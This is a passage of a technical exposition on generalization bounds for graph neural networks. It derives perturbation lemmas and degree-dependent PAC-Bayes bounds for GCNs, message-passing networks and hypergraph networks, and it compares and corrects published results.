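The theorem assumes that the training graphs and the new graph are drawn independently from one distribution, but nodes within a graph can depend on each other in any way. The graphs must be independent because the PAC-Bayes theorem relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs independent examples. In the bound, m is therefore the number of training graphs, not nodes. With 1,002 training graphs of 100 nodes each, using the number of nodes as m would make the bound about ten times smaller without justification, since 100 connected nodes may carry little more information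 than one.

Classifying the nodes of a single large graph therefore needs other tools. Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* that one must first decide which distribution the expected error is taken over.

The theorem also assumes that no layer is wider than h, no node's input features have a norm above B, and no node has more than D − 1 neighbours. The limits B and D must hold for every graph that could occur, because the conversion from noisy to trained weights requires the noise to be harmless on every possible input. Liao and colleagues remark that both are easy to estimate from data, but a new graph could contain a node with more neighbours than any node in the training graphs.

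We can remedy this by fixing D in advance and counting every training graph whose maximum degree exceeds D as a margin error. The theorem then applies to a modified network that gives such graphs a score of zero for every class. Since ties count as errors, the original network makes no more errors than the modified one, so the guarantee also holds for the original network. The same method works for B.

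### Why one long input vector is not enough

A graph with N nodes and h features per node can be written as one vector with Nh entries. If all graphs in the dataset had the same edges, a convolution would be a fixed linear map on such vectors, and we could apply the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound without a new proof. The matrix of this map has one block P_ij W_kᵀ for each pair of nodes (i, j). Its spectral norm is ‖P‖ · ‖W_k‖ = ‖W_k‖, since ‖P‖ = 1, so multiplying by P does not change the product of the spectral norms.

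However, the number of nodes enters the bound in other ways. If every node's features have norm B, the long vector has norm √N · B, which is the limit on ‖X‖_F that Yi uses. The readout cancels the factor √N, because averaging N rows is a linear map with spectral norm 1/√N. The width of the large matrices is a more serious problem. It is Nh, so the factor √h in the ordinary bound becomes √(Nh), even though each layer still has at most h² different weights.

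The bound therefore grows at least like √N, which is about 25 for the largest graph in PROTEINS. It can grow faster because the Frobenius norm of each large convolution matrix is ‖P‖_F · ‖W_k‖_F. For a graph without edges, P is the identity and ‖P‖_F = √N, so the bound can grow in proportion to N.

These factors arise because the long-vector approach ignores that all nodes share their weights, as also happened with convolutions on images. It also fails when graphs have different edges, because the large matrices then change from one example to the next. A better proof adds noise only to the shared h × h matrices and calculates how far this noise moves the output for any permitted graph.

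### Why ReLU rules out the spectral norm of the features

For ordinary networks, the perturbation lemma follows the length of one vector from layer to layer. With a matrix of features, it would be natural to follow its spectral norm instead, because

‖P H W‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖H‖ · ‖W‖ = ‖H‖ · ‖W‖,

and neither the degree nor the number of nodes would appear. But the proof must also account for the ReLU, which can increase the spectral norm of a matrix, as Liao and colleagues observe. For example,

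[1 1; −1 1] has spectral norm √2 ≈ 1.41.

The ReLU turns this matrix into

[1 1; 0 1], which has spectral norm (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.62.

The increase can be much larger for bigger matrices. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with entries ±1 and perpendicular rows has spectral norm 32. For some of these matrices, replacing the negative entries with zeros raises the norm above 512. A recursion on the spectral norm would have to allow for such increases at every layer.

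The ReLU never increases the norm of a row or the distance between two corresponding rows. Liao and colleagues therefore track the largest feature norm of any node. The node that attains it can differ from layer to layer.

This solves the problem with the ReLU, but now the mixing step can increase the norm. Row i of PH is a sum of the rows of H with coefficients P_ij, so its norm is at most the largest row norm of H times the sum of these coefficients. That sum has d_i non-zero terms, and every d_j is at least 1, so

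Σ_j P_ij = Σ_j 1/√(d_i d_j) ≤ d_i/√d_i = √d_i ≤ √D.

Ignoring the weights, one convolution can therefore multiply the largest feature norm by at most √D. If all nodes have the same degree, every non-zero coefficient is 1/d_i and the sum is 1. Growth occurs only at nodes that have more neighbours than at least one of their neighbours has.

### The perturbation lemma for graphs

Let U_i be the change to W_i, and suppose that ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖/L for every layer. Lemma 3.1 of Liao and colleagues states that, for every permitted graph, the vector of scores changes by at most

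e · B · D^((L−1)/2) · ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · Σ_i ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖.

This is the ordinary perturbation lemma with the additional factor D^((L−1)/2).

For the proof, let Φ_k be the largest norm of any row of H_k. Let H_k′ be the features in the perturbed network, and let Ψ_k be the largest norm of any row of H_k′ − H_k. We first need a limit on the features themselves. The mixing step multiplies the largest norm by at most √D, the weights by at most ‖W_k‖, and the ReLU does not increase it. Therefore

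Φ_k ≤ √D · ‖W_k‖ · Φ_{k−1},

and since Φ_0 ≤ B,

Φ_k ≤ B · D^(k/2) · ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_k‖.

Next we bound the change. Before the ReLU, the features in layer k change by

P(H_{k−1}′ − H_{k−1})(W_k + U_k) + P H_{k−1} U_k.

The first term passes on the error from earlier layers, and the second is the new error from U_k. Both contain P, so both can gain a factor of √D:

Ψ_k ≤ √D · (1 + 1/L) · ‖W_k‖ · Ψ_{k−1} + √D · ‖U_k‖ · Φ_{k−1}.

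Now divide both sides by the limit on Φ_k and write E_k for the left side after the division. All factors of √D cancel, which leaves

E_k ≤ (1 + 1/L) · E_{k−1} + ‖U_k‖/‖W_k‖, with E_0 = 0.

This is exactly the recursion for an ordinary network. In the readout, the average of N rows is no longer than the longest of them. The scores therefore change by at most

(1 + 1/L) · ‖W_L‖ · Ψ_{L−1} + ‖U_L‖ · Φ_{L−1}.

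The readout does not contain P, so it adds one more step to the recursion without another factor of √D. Since (1 + 1/L)^L < e, the lemma follows, with one factor of √D for each of the L − 1 convolutions.

The number of nodes N does not appear in the bound because the readout averages over the nodes. If it summed over them instead, the same argument would give an additional factor of N.

In effect, the lemma treats a GCN as an ordinary network in which the spectral norm of every layer except the last is √D times larger. In the earlier example of ten layers with spectral norm 1, B = 1, and a change of spectral norm 0.001 in every layer, an ordinary network's output can change by at most 0.027. For a GCN on graphs with D = 4, the bound is 2^9 = 512 times larger, about 13.9.

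### From the lemma to the bound

The PAC-Bayes argument now works as it did for ordinary networks. Liao and colleagues use a slightly sharper conversion from noisy to trained weights, which reduces the KL divergence's contribution to the bound by a factor of four.

Mixing and averaging are linear, so the earlier rescaling still gives every layer the same spectral norm β without changing the network's output. All nodes share the noise matrices U_i, which are at most h × h whatever the size of the graph. The earlier bound of σ√(2h ln(4Lh)) on their spectral norms therefore still holds with probability at least ½.

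By the perturbation lemma, this noise changes every score by less than γ/4 if we choose

σ = γ / (42 · B · D^((L−1)/2) · L · β̃^(L−1) · √(h ln(4Lh))),

where β̃ is the grid value near β. The permitted noise is smaller than for an ordinary network by a factor of D^((L−1)/2). The KL divergence is proportional to 1/σ², so it is larger by a factor of D^(L−1).

The grid needs no more points than before, because the degree lowers both ends of the relevant range of β by the same factor. Liao and colleagues verify that the lower end still guarantees the lemma's condition ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖/L.

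The result is their Theorem 3.2. For a threshold γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every GCN of the given architecture satisfies

error on new graphs ≤ training margin error at γ + O( √( B² D^(L−1) L² h ln(Lh) · Π_i ‖W_i‖² · Σ_i (‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖²) / (γ² m) + ln(Lm/δ)/m ) ).

The printed version also divides the last logarithm by γ², the same slip as in the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem. If we replace ln(Lh) with ln(4Lh) and take the square root of each factor in the main term, the hidden constant is about 81, compared with 323 in the ordinary bound. The difference comes entirely from the sharper conversion.

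### A check on single-node graphs

An ordinary input vector is a graph with one node and no edges. The node has degree 0, so D = 1 and P = 1. A convolution then only multiplies the vector by W_k and applies the ReLU, and the readout averages over a single node, so the GCN is an ordinary ReLU network. Since D^(L−1) = 1, Theorem 3.2 reduces to the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues.

The theorem also gives a sensible bound for graphs with many nodes and no edges. On these graphs, the network processes each node separately and averages the results. D is still 1, so the bound does not grow with the number of nodes N, whereas the bound from the long-vector approach could grow in proportion to N.

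We cannot tell from these checks whether D^(L−1) is the right factor for graphs with edges, because the checks have D = 1 and any power of 1 is 1.

### How much the degree factor matters

The square root turns D^(L−1) into D^((L−1)/2) in the complexity term. The table lists this factor for several degrees, including the largest degrees in PROTEINS and in COLLAB, a dataset of 5,000 social network graphs.

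| Largest degree | D | Factor at L = 2 | Factor at L = 4 | Factor at L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edges) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.2 | 11 | 56 |
| 25 (PROTEINS) | 26 | 5.1 | 133 | 3,450 |
| 491 (COLLAB) | 492 | 22 | 10,900 | 5.4 million |

At L = 4 the network has only three convolutions, but the degree makes the complexity term 133 times larger for PROTEINS and about 10,900 times larger for COLLAB. Because the main term falls like 1/√m, offsetting these factors would take 26³ = 17,576 times as many training graphs for PROTEINS and about 119 million times as many for COLLAB.

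A larger margin cannot offset the factor either. The ReLU does not increase the Frobenius norm of the features, ‖P‖ is 1, and the readout cancels the factor √N in the norm of the input. The norm of the score vector is therefore at most B times the product of the spectral norms, whatever the degree, and the margin is at most √2 times the norm of the score vector.

For PROTEINS, with L = 4 and width 128, the main term is smallest when the margin is as large as possible and the weight matrices have rank one, which makes every ratio ‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖ equal to 1. Even then, the term is about 670 before the constant of 81 is included. Without the degree factor it would be about 5, so the bound would still be vacuous, but the degree factor accounts for most of its size.

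Part of the factor is easy to remove. The estimate √D for the row sums allows neighbours with d_j = 1, but any neighbour has at least one edge as well as its self-loop, so d_j is at least 2. For D ≥ 2, the row sum is then at most

1/D + (D − 1)/√(2D),

which is 3.5 instead of 5.1 for D = 26, and 15.7 instead of 22.2 for D = 492. At L = 4 this makes the bound about three times smaller for both datasets. The centre of a star attains the new limit, so no better estimate of a single row sum is possible in terms of D alone.

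The larger problem is that the proof includes a factor of the worst row sum for every layer. Consider a star with 25 outer nodes, so that D = 26. Give every node the same nonnegative feature vector of norm 1, and let all weight matrices be the identity. After the first convolution, the centre's features have norm 3.5, but the outer nodes' features have norm only 0.64. The centre therefore receives less in the next convolution, and its norm is 2.3 after the second and 2.9 after the third. The proof allows for a norm of 133 after three convolutions. In a complete graph, where all nodes are neighbours, every row sum is 1 and the features do not grow, yet the bound still includes the full degree factor.

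Later proofs avoid the factor. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, track the Frobenius norm of the whole feature matrix instead of the norm of its largest row. *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the maximum degree with the spectral norm of P.

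## Extending the bound to message passing and other graph architectures

A GCN has a separate weight matrix in each layer. Many other graph networks use the same weights at every step. For these networks, the perturbation lemma contains a sum instead of a product, and the rescaling that gave every layer the same norm no longer works. The PAC-Bayes proof therefore needs a new quantity for its grid.

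### Message passing with shared weights

In the message-passing graph neural network (MPGNN) that Liao and colleagues study, every node v has input features x_v and current features z_v, which start at zero. The network repeats three operations L − 1 times:

- Message: each node u sends the vector g(z_u) to its neighbours.
- Aggregation: each node v adds up the messages it receives.
- Update: node v replaces z_v with φ(x_v W_1 + ρ(sum of messages) W_2).

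The readout, with weight matrix W_L, is the same as in a GCN. The functions g, ρ and φ are fixed nonlinearities that map zero to zero, such as the ReLU or tanh. The network has three weight matrices, however many steps it takes. Unlike a GCN, it reuses the input features in every update.

The percolation complexity of the network is

C = C_g · C_ρ · C_φ · ‖W_2‖,

where C_g, C_ρ and C_φ are the Lipschitz constants of the nonlinearities. It limits how much one step can magnify a change in the features of a single neighbour. For the ReLU and tanh the constants are 1, so C = ‖W_2‖. A node receives at most D messages if we allow for a self-loop, and therefore one step can multiply the largest feature norm by at most DC.

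### From a product to a geometric series

Let Φ_k be the largest norm of any node's features after k steps. The input features contribute at most C_φ‖W_1‖B to an update, and the messages contribute at most DC · Φ_{k−1}:

Φ_k ≤ C_φ‖W_1‖B + DC · Φ_{k−1}, with Φ_0 = 0.

Repeating this L − 1 times gives Φ_{L−1} ≤ C_φ‖W_1‖B · S, where

S = 1 + DC + (DC)² + … + (DC)^(L−2) = ((DC)^(L−1) − 1)/(DC − 1).

The term (DC)^j comes from input features that have travelled along j edges. These terms form a sum because every update adds the input features again. Liao and colleagues attribute the geometric series to the shared weights, but sharing only makes the ratio between successive terms constant. A GCN with shared weights would have a single power of ‖W‖ instead of a sum.

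| DC | S at L = 4 | S at L = 6 | S at L = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 31 | 1,023 |

If DC is below 1, S stays below 1/(1 − DC) at any depth. If DC = 1, the fraction is 0/0, but the sum is L − 1. If DC is above 1, S grows exponentially with depth, and Liao and colleagues found DC > 1 on every dataset they used. On PROTEINS, where D = 26, DC is below 1 only if C is below 0.038. With C = 1 and L = 4, S is 703.

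For the perturbation lemma, let η be the largest of the three ratios ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖, and suppose that η ≤ 1/L. The scores then change by at most

e · B · L · η · C_φ · ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_L‖ · S.

To prove this, let Ψ_k be the largest change in any node's features after k steps. It satisfies

Ψ_k ≤ (1 + η) · DC · Ψ_{k−1} + η · (C_φ‖W_1‖B + DC · Φ_{k−1}).

The last bracket is at most C_φ‖W_1‖B · (1 + … + (DC)^(k−1)). The remaining steps multiply this new error by at most (DC)^(L−1−k), apart from factors of 1 + η, and every term of the resulting sum appears in S. Each of the L − 1 steps therefore contributes at most η · C_φ‖W_1‖B · S, and so does the change in W_L, which gives the factor L. The factors of 1 + η multiply to less than e.

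Liao and colleagues treat DC = 1 separately and obtain (L + 1)² instead of L · S. The separate case is unnecessary because the argument above also holds for DC = 1, where L · S = L(L − 1).

### A Rademacher bound from computation trees

Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, had already bounded the Rademacher complexity of message passing networks. For binary classification, they apply a sigmoid classifier to each node's final features and average the resulting probabilities over the graph.

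Their proof replaces graphs with trees. A node's final features depend only on the node itself and on nodes it can reach within the number of message-passing steps. Unrolling these dependencies gives a computation tree with the node at its root. The prediction for a graph is the average prediction over its nodes' trees, which equals the expected prediction for a randomly chosen tree. The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima, so the complexity on graphs is at most the expected complexity when we draw one tree from each graph.

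Message passing cannot distinguish two graphs that produce the same trees. For example, if all nodes have the same input features, a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles produce identical trees, because every node has two neighbours. The network therefore gives both graphs the same scores. If their labels differ, it must misclassify at least one of them, however small the complexity term is.

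For a single tree, Garg and colleagues bound the effect of changing the weights by a recursion like the one for Ψ_k. The messages are summed, so their order doesn't matter, and the proof can replace the changes in all the subtrees by D times the largest. A cover of the weights then gives a cover of the predictions, with

ln(size of the cover) ≤ 3h² · ln(1 + constant/ε),

where the constant depends on the norms, the degree and the depth. The factor 3h² does not grow with depth because all steps share their weights. Dudley's integral turns this into

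Rademacher complexity ≤ 4/(γm) + (24 · h · ‖W_L‖ · Z/(γ√m)) · √(3 ln Q).

Here Z is an upper limit on the length of a node's final feature vector, and ln Q grows roughly in proportion to L when DC > 1. If every coordinate of φ has absolute value at most b, as with tanh and b = 1, then every feature vector has length at most b√h, and the bound does not grow exponentially with depth even when DC > 1. Garg and colleagues summarise the bound as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors, next to a bound for recurrent networks, which process sequences.

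| Size of DC | Message passing | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | hD/(γ√m) | h/(γ√m) |
| Equal to 1 | hDL/(γ√m) | hL/(γ√m) |
| Above 1 | hD√(hL)/(γ√m) | h√(hL)/(γ√m) |

For the recurrent network, the rows refer to the spectral norm of its recurrent weights. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a sequence is a tree with branching factor 1, which explains the similarity. The similarity is even closer than the table suggests, because in the first two rows the degree enters Z only through DC, which is at most 1, so the separate factor D is unnecessary.

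Garg and colleagues also state that one can use the norms of the trained weights in the bound without fixing limits on them in advance. As with Lemma A.8 for ordinary networks, this requires a grid over the norms and makes the bound slightly larger.

Stopping Dudley's integral at 1 gives a larger improvement. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, so the integral need not include larger distances. Z and 1/γ then move inside the logarithm, as the norm product did in Long and Sedghi's bound for convolutional networks, and the bound depends mainly on the number of parameters. For h = 128 and the 1,002 training graphs of PROTEINS, √(3h²/m) is about 7 before constants and logarithms. The bound is still vacuous, but it no longer grows exponentially with depth, even for ReLU networks.

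### Theorem 3.4 and the loss of rescaling

The earlier rescaling of ReLU networks would change the function a tanh network computes, because tanh(2) is 0.96 whereas 2 · tanh(1) is 1.52. Even if g, ρ and φ were all ReLUs, we could balance only W_1 against W_L, because the features combine contributions that have passed through W_2 once, twice and so on. Rescaling W_2 would multiply each contribution by a different power of the scaling factor.

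So Liao and colleagues need a new quantity to replace the average norm. Let s be the smallest of the three spectral norms, and let

T = C_φ · ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_L‖ · S,

so that no score exceeds B · T. If every noise matrix has spectral norm at most t, then η ≤ t/s, and the lemma limits the change in the scores to e · B · L · t · T/s. They define

β = max(1/s, T^(1/L)),

which guarantees that T/s ≤ β^(L+1). The proof can then choose the noise level from a grid value β̃ near β:

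σ = γ/(42 · B · L · β̃^(L+1) · √(h ln(4Lh))).

The useful range of β is finite for the same reasons as before. Four grid points cover it when L = 4 and there are 1,002 graphs. Including 1/s in β also ensures that the noise satisfies the lemma's condition η ≤ 1/L.

Theorem 3.4 states that, for a threshold γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such network satisfies

error on new graphs ≤ training margin error at γ + O( √( B² β^(2L+2) L² h ln(Lh) · (‖W_1‖_F² + ‖W_2‖_F² + ‖W_L‖_F²) / (γ² m) + ln((L + 1)m/δ)/m ) ).

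As in the GCN theorem, the printed version also divides the last logarithm by γ².

Replacing T/s by β^(L+1) can make the bound much looser. For example, if D = 26, L = 4, the Lipschitz constants are 1 and the three spectral norms are 1, then T/s = 703 but β^5 is about 3,600. If ‖W_1‖ falls to 0.1, the network's largest possible output shrinks tenfold and T/s is still 703, but 1/s is now 10, so β^5 rises to 100,000. A grid over T/s itself, with infinitely many points and shrinking shares of δ as in the covering proof, would avoid this loss.

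### Degree, width and weight norms compared

The oldest of the three bounds uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner bounded the VC dimension of graph networks in 2018. *Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (2022) explains that their network repeats one message-passing step until the features stop changing, and predicts from a designated node.

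The table follows Liao and colleagues' comparison for unbounded activations and DC well above 1. It omits constants, and |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared Frobenius norms.

| Bound | Graph | Width | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension, sigmoid or tanh | N | h³ or h⁴ | no norms |
| Garg and colleagues | D^(L−1) · √(L ln D) | h√(ln h) | ‖W_L‖ · Z, times the root of a logarithm |
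| Theorem 3.4 | D^(L−1−2/L) | √(h ln h) | T^(1+1/L) · \|w\| |

The VC bound appears with different powers of h because Liao and colleagues express it in terms of all h² weights and obtain h⁴N/√m, whereas Garg and colleagues treat hidden units and feature dimensions separately and obtain h³N/√m. For PROTEINS and h = 128, these expressions are about 5 billion and 41 million. For piecewise polynomial activations such as the ReLU, the VC dimension is only of order h⁴ N ln N, which gives a bound of about 33,000. Since this bound contains no norms, it can still be the smallest for a deep network. For example, S alone is about 475,000 when DC = 26 and L = 6.

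Liao and colleagues conclude that Theorem 3.4 improves on the Rademacher bound in both degree and width, and their measured values are mostly consistent with this. However, the bound improves in width only when the weight matrices have low or nearly low rank. If all singular values of W_2 are equal, ‖W_2‖_F is √h times ‖W_2‖, so √h · |w| grows at least like h, as in the Rademacher bound.

Theorem 3.4 improves on the degree dependence of the older Rademacher bound only because the proof of that bound has a loose step. Garg and colleagues bound the features of the root's children by the sum that applies to the root, which has one term too many. Removing that term changes D^(L−1) to D^(L−2), which is smaller than the power of D in Theorem 3.4. For COLLAB, where D = 492 and L = 4, the degree factor in Theorem 3.4 is about 22 times smaller than the one in the Rademacher bound as printed, but about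 22 times larger after the correction. The perturbation lemma for Theorem 3.4 also contains only D^(L−2), and the rest of the theorem's exponent comes from the choice of β.

### A recipe for other architectures

These proofs suggest how to derive a bound for a new architecture. We first prove a perturbation lemma, usually by tracking, layer by layer, the largest features and their largest change. Next we choose a single quantity, computed from the weights, that determines how much noise the lemma allows. Finally we cover the useful range of this quantity with a grid and divide δ among the grid points. *Generalization Performance of Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Wang, Arce and Tong, 2025) describes similar requirements and identifies the perturbation analysis as the main difficulty.

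The grid quantity needs as much care as the lemma. Liao and colleagues see no general method for finding it, since it depends on both the lemma and the architecture. It can be the average norm for networks with only ReLU activations, no shared weights and no repeated input.

### Adversarially altered graphs

An adversary may change each node's features by a vector of length at most ε, and perhaps also add or remove edges. The robust margin of a graph is its smallest margin over all permitted changes, and the robust error is the probability that this margin is not positive. Sun and Lin bound the robust error of GCNs and MPGNNs by the robust margin error on the training set plus a complexity term.

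The most harmful change depends on the weights, so adding noise to the weights may also change the adversary's choice. But if the set of permitted changes is fixed, the minimum values of two functions over that set differ by at most the largest difference between the functions on it. It is therefore enough to apply the perturbation lemma to every altered graph. Each altered graph has node features of norm at most B + ε, so the complexity term grows only by a factor of (B + ε)/B. This is a 10% increase when B = 1 and ε = 0.1.

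Changes to the edges add no factor to the complexity term, because the normalised diffusion matrix has spectral norm 1 for every graph. Sun and Lin infer that one can ignore edge attacks there and concentrate on their effect in training. Edge attacks can still greatly raise the other term of the bound, the robust margin error on the training graphs.

Sun and Lin's message-passing networks have separate weights at each step, and their bound contains a power of ‖P‖ instead of the power of the degree. Their β still includes 1/s, where s is now the smallest norm among 2L − 1 matrices, so a single matrix with a small norm can dominate the bound.

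In *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) try to tighten this result with noise that differs by direction, as described earlier for ordinary networks. Their bound replaces h ln(Lh) with the number of classes K and removes 1/s. For K = 2, h = 128 and L = 4, the first change would make the complexity term about 20 times smaller.

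However, the proof of the factor K has the same two gaps as it does for ordinary networks. Taking the K directions from the derivative at a single input is particularly risky here, because the adversary can choose an altered graph whose scores depend on other directions.

Removing 1/s does not depend on these gaps. The ordinary perturbation lemma stays true if we replace every spectral norm below 1 with 1, because its proof uses only upper bounds on the norms. Weight changes then no longer need to be small relative to a matrix with a tiny norm. In the example with ‖W_1‖ = 0.1, the lemma's factor would be 703 instead of the 100,000 that β gives.

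### Hypergraphs and topological networks

A hyperedge in a hypergraph can join any number of nodes, for example all the people who wrote a paper together. Wang and colleagues prove bounds for four kinds of hypergraph network. One of them, UniGCN, adds up the node features within each hyperedge, applies the weights and a ReLU, and distributes the results back to the nodes.

Its perturbation lemma multiplies the ordinary one by q^(L−1), where

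q = (most neighbours of a node) × (most hyperedges containing a node) × (most nodes in a hyperedge).

With at most ten neighbours per node, five hyperedges per node and four nodes per hyperedge, q is 200, so three propagation steps multiply the bound by 8 million. The printed theorem has q^(L−1) inside the square root, which would reduce this factor to about 2,800. This reduction is not justified, because σ is proportional to 1/q^(L−1) and the KL divergence therefore contains q^(2L−2).

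An ordinary graph is a hypergraph in which every hyperedge has two nodes, so this factor can be compared with the one in the GCN lemma. The largest degree in PROTEINS is 25, which gives q = 25 · 25 · 2 = 1,250 per step, compared with √26 ≈ 5.1 in the GCN lemma. The networks are not identical, but much of the difference arises because the hypergraph proof counts neighbours and hyperedges without using UniGCN's normalisation.

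Yi notes that researchers have also extended the PAC-Bayes approach to topological neural networks, which can attach features to edges and triangles as well as nodes. In such a network, two edges may exchange messages if they share a node or belong to the same triangle, with a different weight matrix for each relation. If a layer adds up these messages, the recursion for the features includes a sum over the relations of the largest number of neighbours under each relation times the norm of its weight matrix. In a graph with D = 5, an edge shares a node with at most six other edges. If it also belongs to at most two triangles, it has at most four neighbours through them. If both spectral norms equal 1 and there is no normalisation, each layer can multiply the largest feature norm by at most 6 + 4 = 10.

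## Replacing the maximum degree by a finer measure of the graph

The degree factor D^((L−1)/2) in the GCN bound of Liao and colleagues is an artifact of their proof. The proof tracks the node with the largest features, but the readout averages over all nodes, so one node with large features has little effect on the result. In 2024 Sun and Lin removed the factor by tracking an average instead, and Yi credits them with showing that it was unnecessary.

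### Tracking the average node

Let H_k be the feature matrix after k convolutions. Its Frobenius norm divided by √N is the root mean square of the nodes' feature norms. One convolution can only increase it by a limited factor, because

‖P H_{k−1} W_k‖_F ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖H_{k−1}‖_F · ‖W_k‖,

and the ReLU never increases a Frobenius norm. If every node's input features have norm at most B, the root mean square starts at B or less. The readout averages N rows, and the length of an average is at most the root mean square of the lengths. The length of the score vector is therefore at most

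B · ‖P‖^(L−1) · ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

Changes to the weights obey the same recursion as in the earlier perturbation lemma, with ‖P‖ in place of √D. If ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖/L for every layer, the scores change by at most

e · B · ‖P‖^(L−1) · ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · Σ_i ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖.

In Lemma 4.3 of Sun and Lin, the normalised diffusion matrix has spectral norm 1, so the lemma does not depend on the graph. The rest of the PAC-Bayes proof stays the same, and the result is the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues with graphs as the training examples. This bound has no degree factor but is still vacuous for PROTEINS and COLLAB.

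Sun and Lin's theorem, as printed, assumes that the spectral norm of the whole feature matrix X is at most B. If N nodes all have the same feature vector of norm 1, the spectral norm of X is √N, so B would have to grow with the graph. But their proof only uses ‖X‖_F/√N, which is at most the largest feature norm of any node. We can therefore keep the per-node limit B of Liao and colleagues instead, as Yi does.

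The argument depends on the readout. Bounding the root mean square of the node norms would not be enough for a network that takes the largest value over the nodes or classifies single nodes, because one node's norm can be √N times the root mean square.

### A star with 100 nodes

Take a star with one hub and 99 leaves. Counting self-loops, the hub has d = 100 and each leaf has d = 2. Every node has the single feature 1, the network has one convolution, and both of its weights are 1. After the convolution:

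- The hub's value is 1/100 + 99/√200 ≈ 7.01.
- Each leaf's value is 1/2 + 1/√200 ≈ 0.57.
- The readout is (7.01 + 99 · 0.57)/100 ≈ 0.64.

The degree-based proof bounds the readout by √100 = 10, and the proof based on ‖P‖ bounds it by 1. The bound of 10 is reasonable for the hub but not for the readout, because the hub is only one of the 100 nodes. The root mean square of the 100 values is 0.90.

*Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* also uses a star to compare the largest row sum of P with its spectral norm, and gives their ratio as √N. With self-loops, the ratio is closer to √(N/2), as the value of 7.01 shows.

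### Networks that add up their messages

Many message-passing networks sum the neighbours' features using the unnormalised adjacency matrix A. Its spectral norm lies between the square root of the largest degree and the largest degree. A star with 99 leaves attains the lower limit, since its largest degree is 99 and ‖A‖ = √99 ≈ 9.95. Over three steps, the relevant powers are the cubes, which are about 985 for the norm and 970,000 for the largest degree.

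*Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* states that the spectral norm is strictly smaller than the largest degree, and Vasileiou and colleagues repeat this for suitable diffusion matrices. For the adjacency matrix A, the inequality is not strict when all nodes have the same degree, as in a ring or a complete graph. ‖A‖ then equals that degree, and the new measure brings no improvement.

In the message-passing network of Liao and colleagues, tracking the root mean square replaces D by ‖A‖ in the geometric series S. For PROTEINS, where the largest degree is 25, S was 703 at L = 4 and C = 1. Depending on the graphs, ‖A‖ is between 5 and 25, so S is now between 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 and 1 + 25 + 625 = 651. Sun and Lin obtain the same highest power, L − 2, for networks with separate weights at each step.

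### A bound from second derivatives

A year before Sun and Lin, *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* had already replaced the degree by ‖P‖, using a different proof and a more general model. Starting from H_0 = X, the convolution layers compute

H_t = φ_t( X U_t + ρ_t(P ψ_t(H_{t−1})) W_t ),

where φ_t, ρ_t and ψ_t are fixed nonlinearities and U_t is now a second weight matrix, not a perturbation. The readout is the same as before. Setting U_t = 0 and making ρ_t and ψ_t the identity gives a GCN. Other choices give message-passing networks, with or without shared weights.

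For Theorem 3.1, fix limits s_i ≥ 1 and r_i ≥ 1 in advance such that W_i and U_i have spectral norm at most s_i and Frobenius norm at most s_i r_i. Let the loss lie between 0 and M, and let h_i be the width of layer i. With probability at least 1 − δ, all such networks satisfy

expected loss ≤ (1 + ε) · training loss + Σ_i √( C · M · h_i · max(‖X‖² ‖P‖^(2(L−1))) · r_i² · Π_j s_j² / m ) + O( ln(1/δ) / m^(3/4) ).

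The maximum is over all inputs that can occur, ε is a small constant, and C depends on the nonlinearities and the loss. The theorem concerns a smooth loss instead of the margin error, so γ does not appear.

The proof adds Gaussian noise with variance σ_i² to the weights of layer i and asks how much the loss rises on average. By Taylor's theorem, the first-order terms average to zero, and the average rise is

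½ · Σ_i σ_i² · Tr(Hessian of layer i) + terms of order σ³.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the second derivative is 2 and the formula gives σ², which is exactly the average rise.

Let a_i be the largest trace for layer i over all possible inputs. Up to constants, the noise in layer i adds σ_i² a_i to the loss, and the layer's share of the KL term is M s_i² r_i²/(σ_i² m). Their sum is smallest when σ_i² makes the two terms equal, which gives √(M a_i s_i² r_i²/m) for each layer.

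We still have to bound a_i. The derivatives of the features with respect to W_i pass through the later convolutions, each of which multiplies their Frobenius norm by at most ‖P‖ times the spectral norm of its weights. The trace involves squares of these derivatives, so the bound on a_i contains ‖P‖ to the power 2(L−1). The graph therefore affects the bound through the same inequality that Sun and Lin use, applied here to derivatives.

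The noise also affects the loss on new graphs, so the trace must be close to its expected value for all networks at once. The proof shows this with a cover, which requires the nonlinearities to have Lipschitz second derivatives, as tanh does. The paper also names the sigmoid, but one would first have to shift it because the model requires nonlinearities that map zero to zero.

The ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the formula can miss the effect of noise there. Suppose the loss is max(w, 0) and w = 0. Noise of standard deviation σ raises the average loss by about 0.40σ. The formula would miss this rise, which is proportional to σ instead of σ², because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink. The paper leaves open whether bounds with ‖P‖ hold under weaker smoothness conditions. Sun and Lin's recursion shows that they do, since it needs only Lipschitz nonlinearities.

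Theorem 3.1 also hides some quantities that matter for its size:

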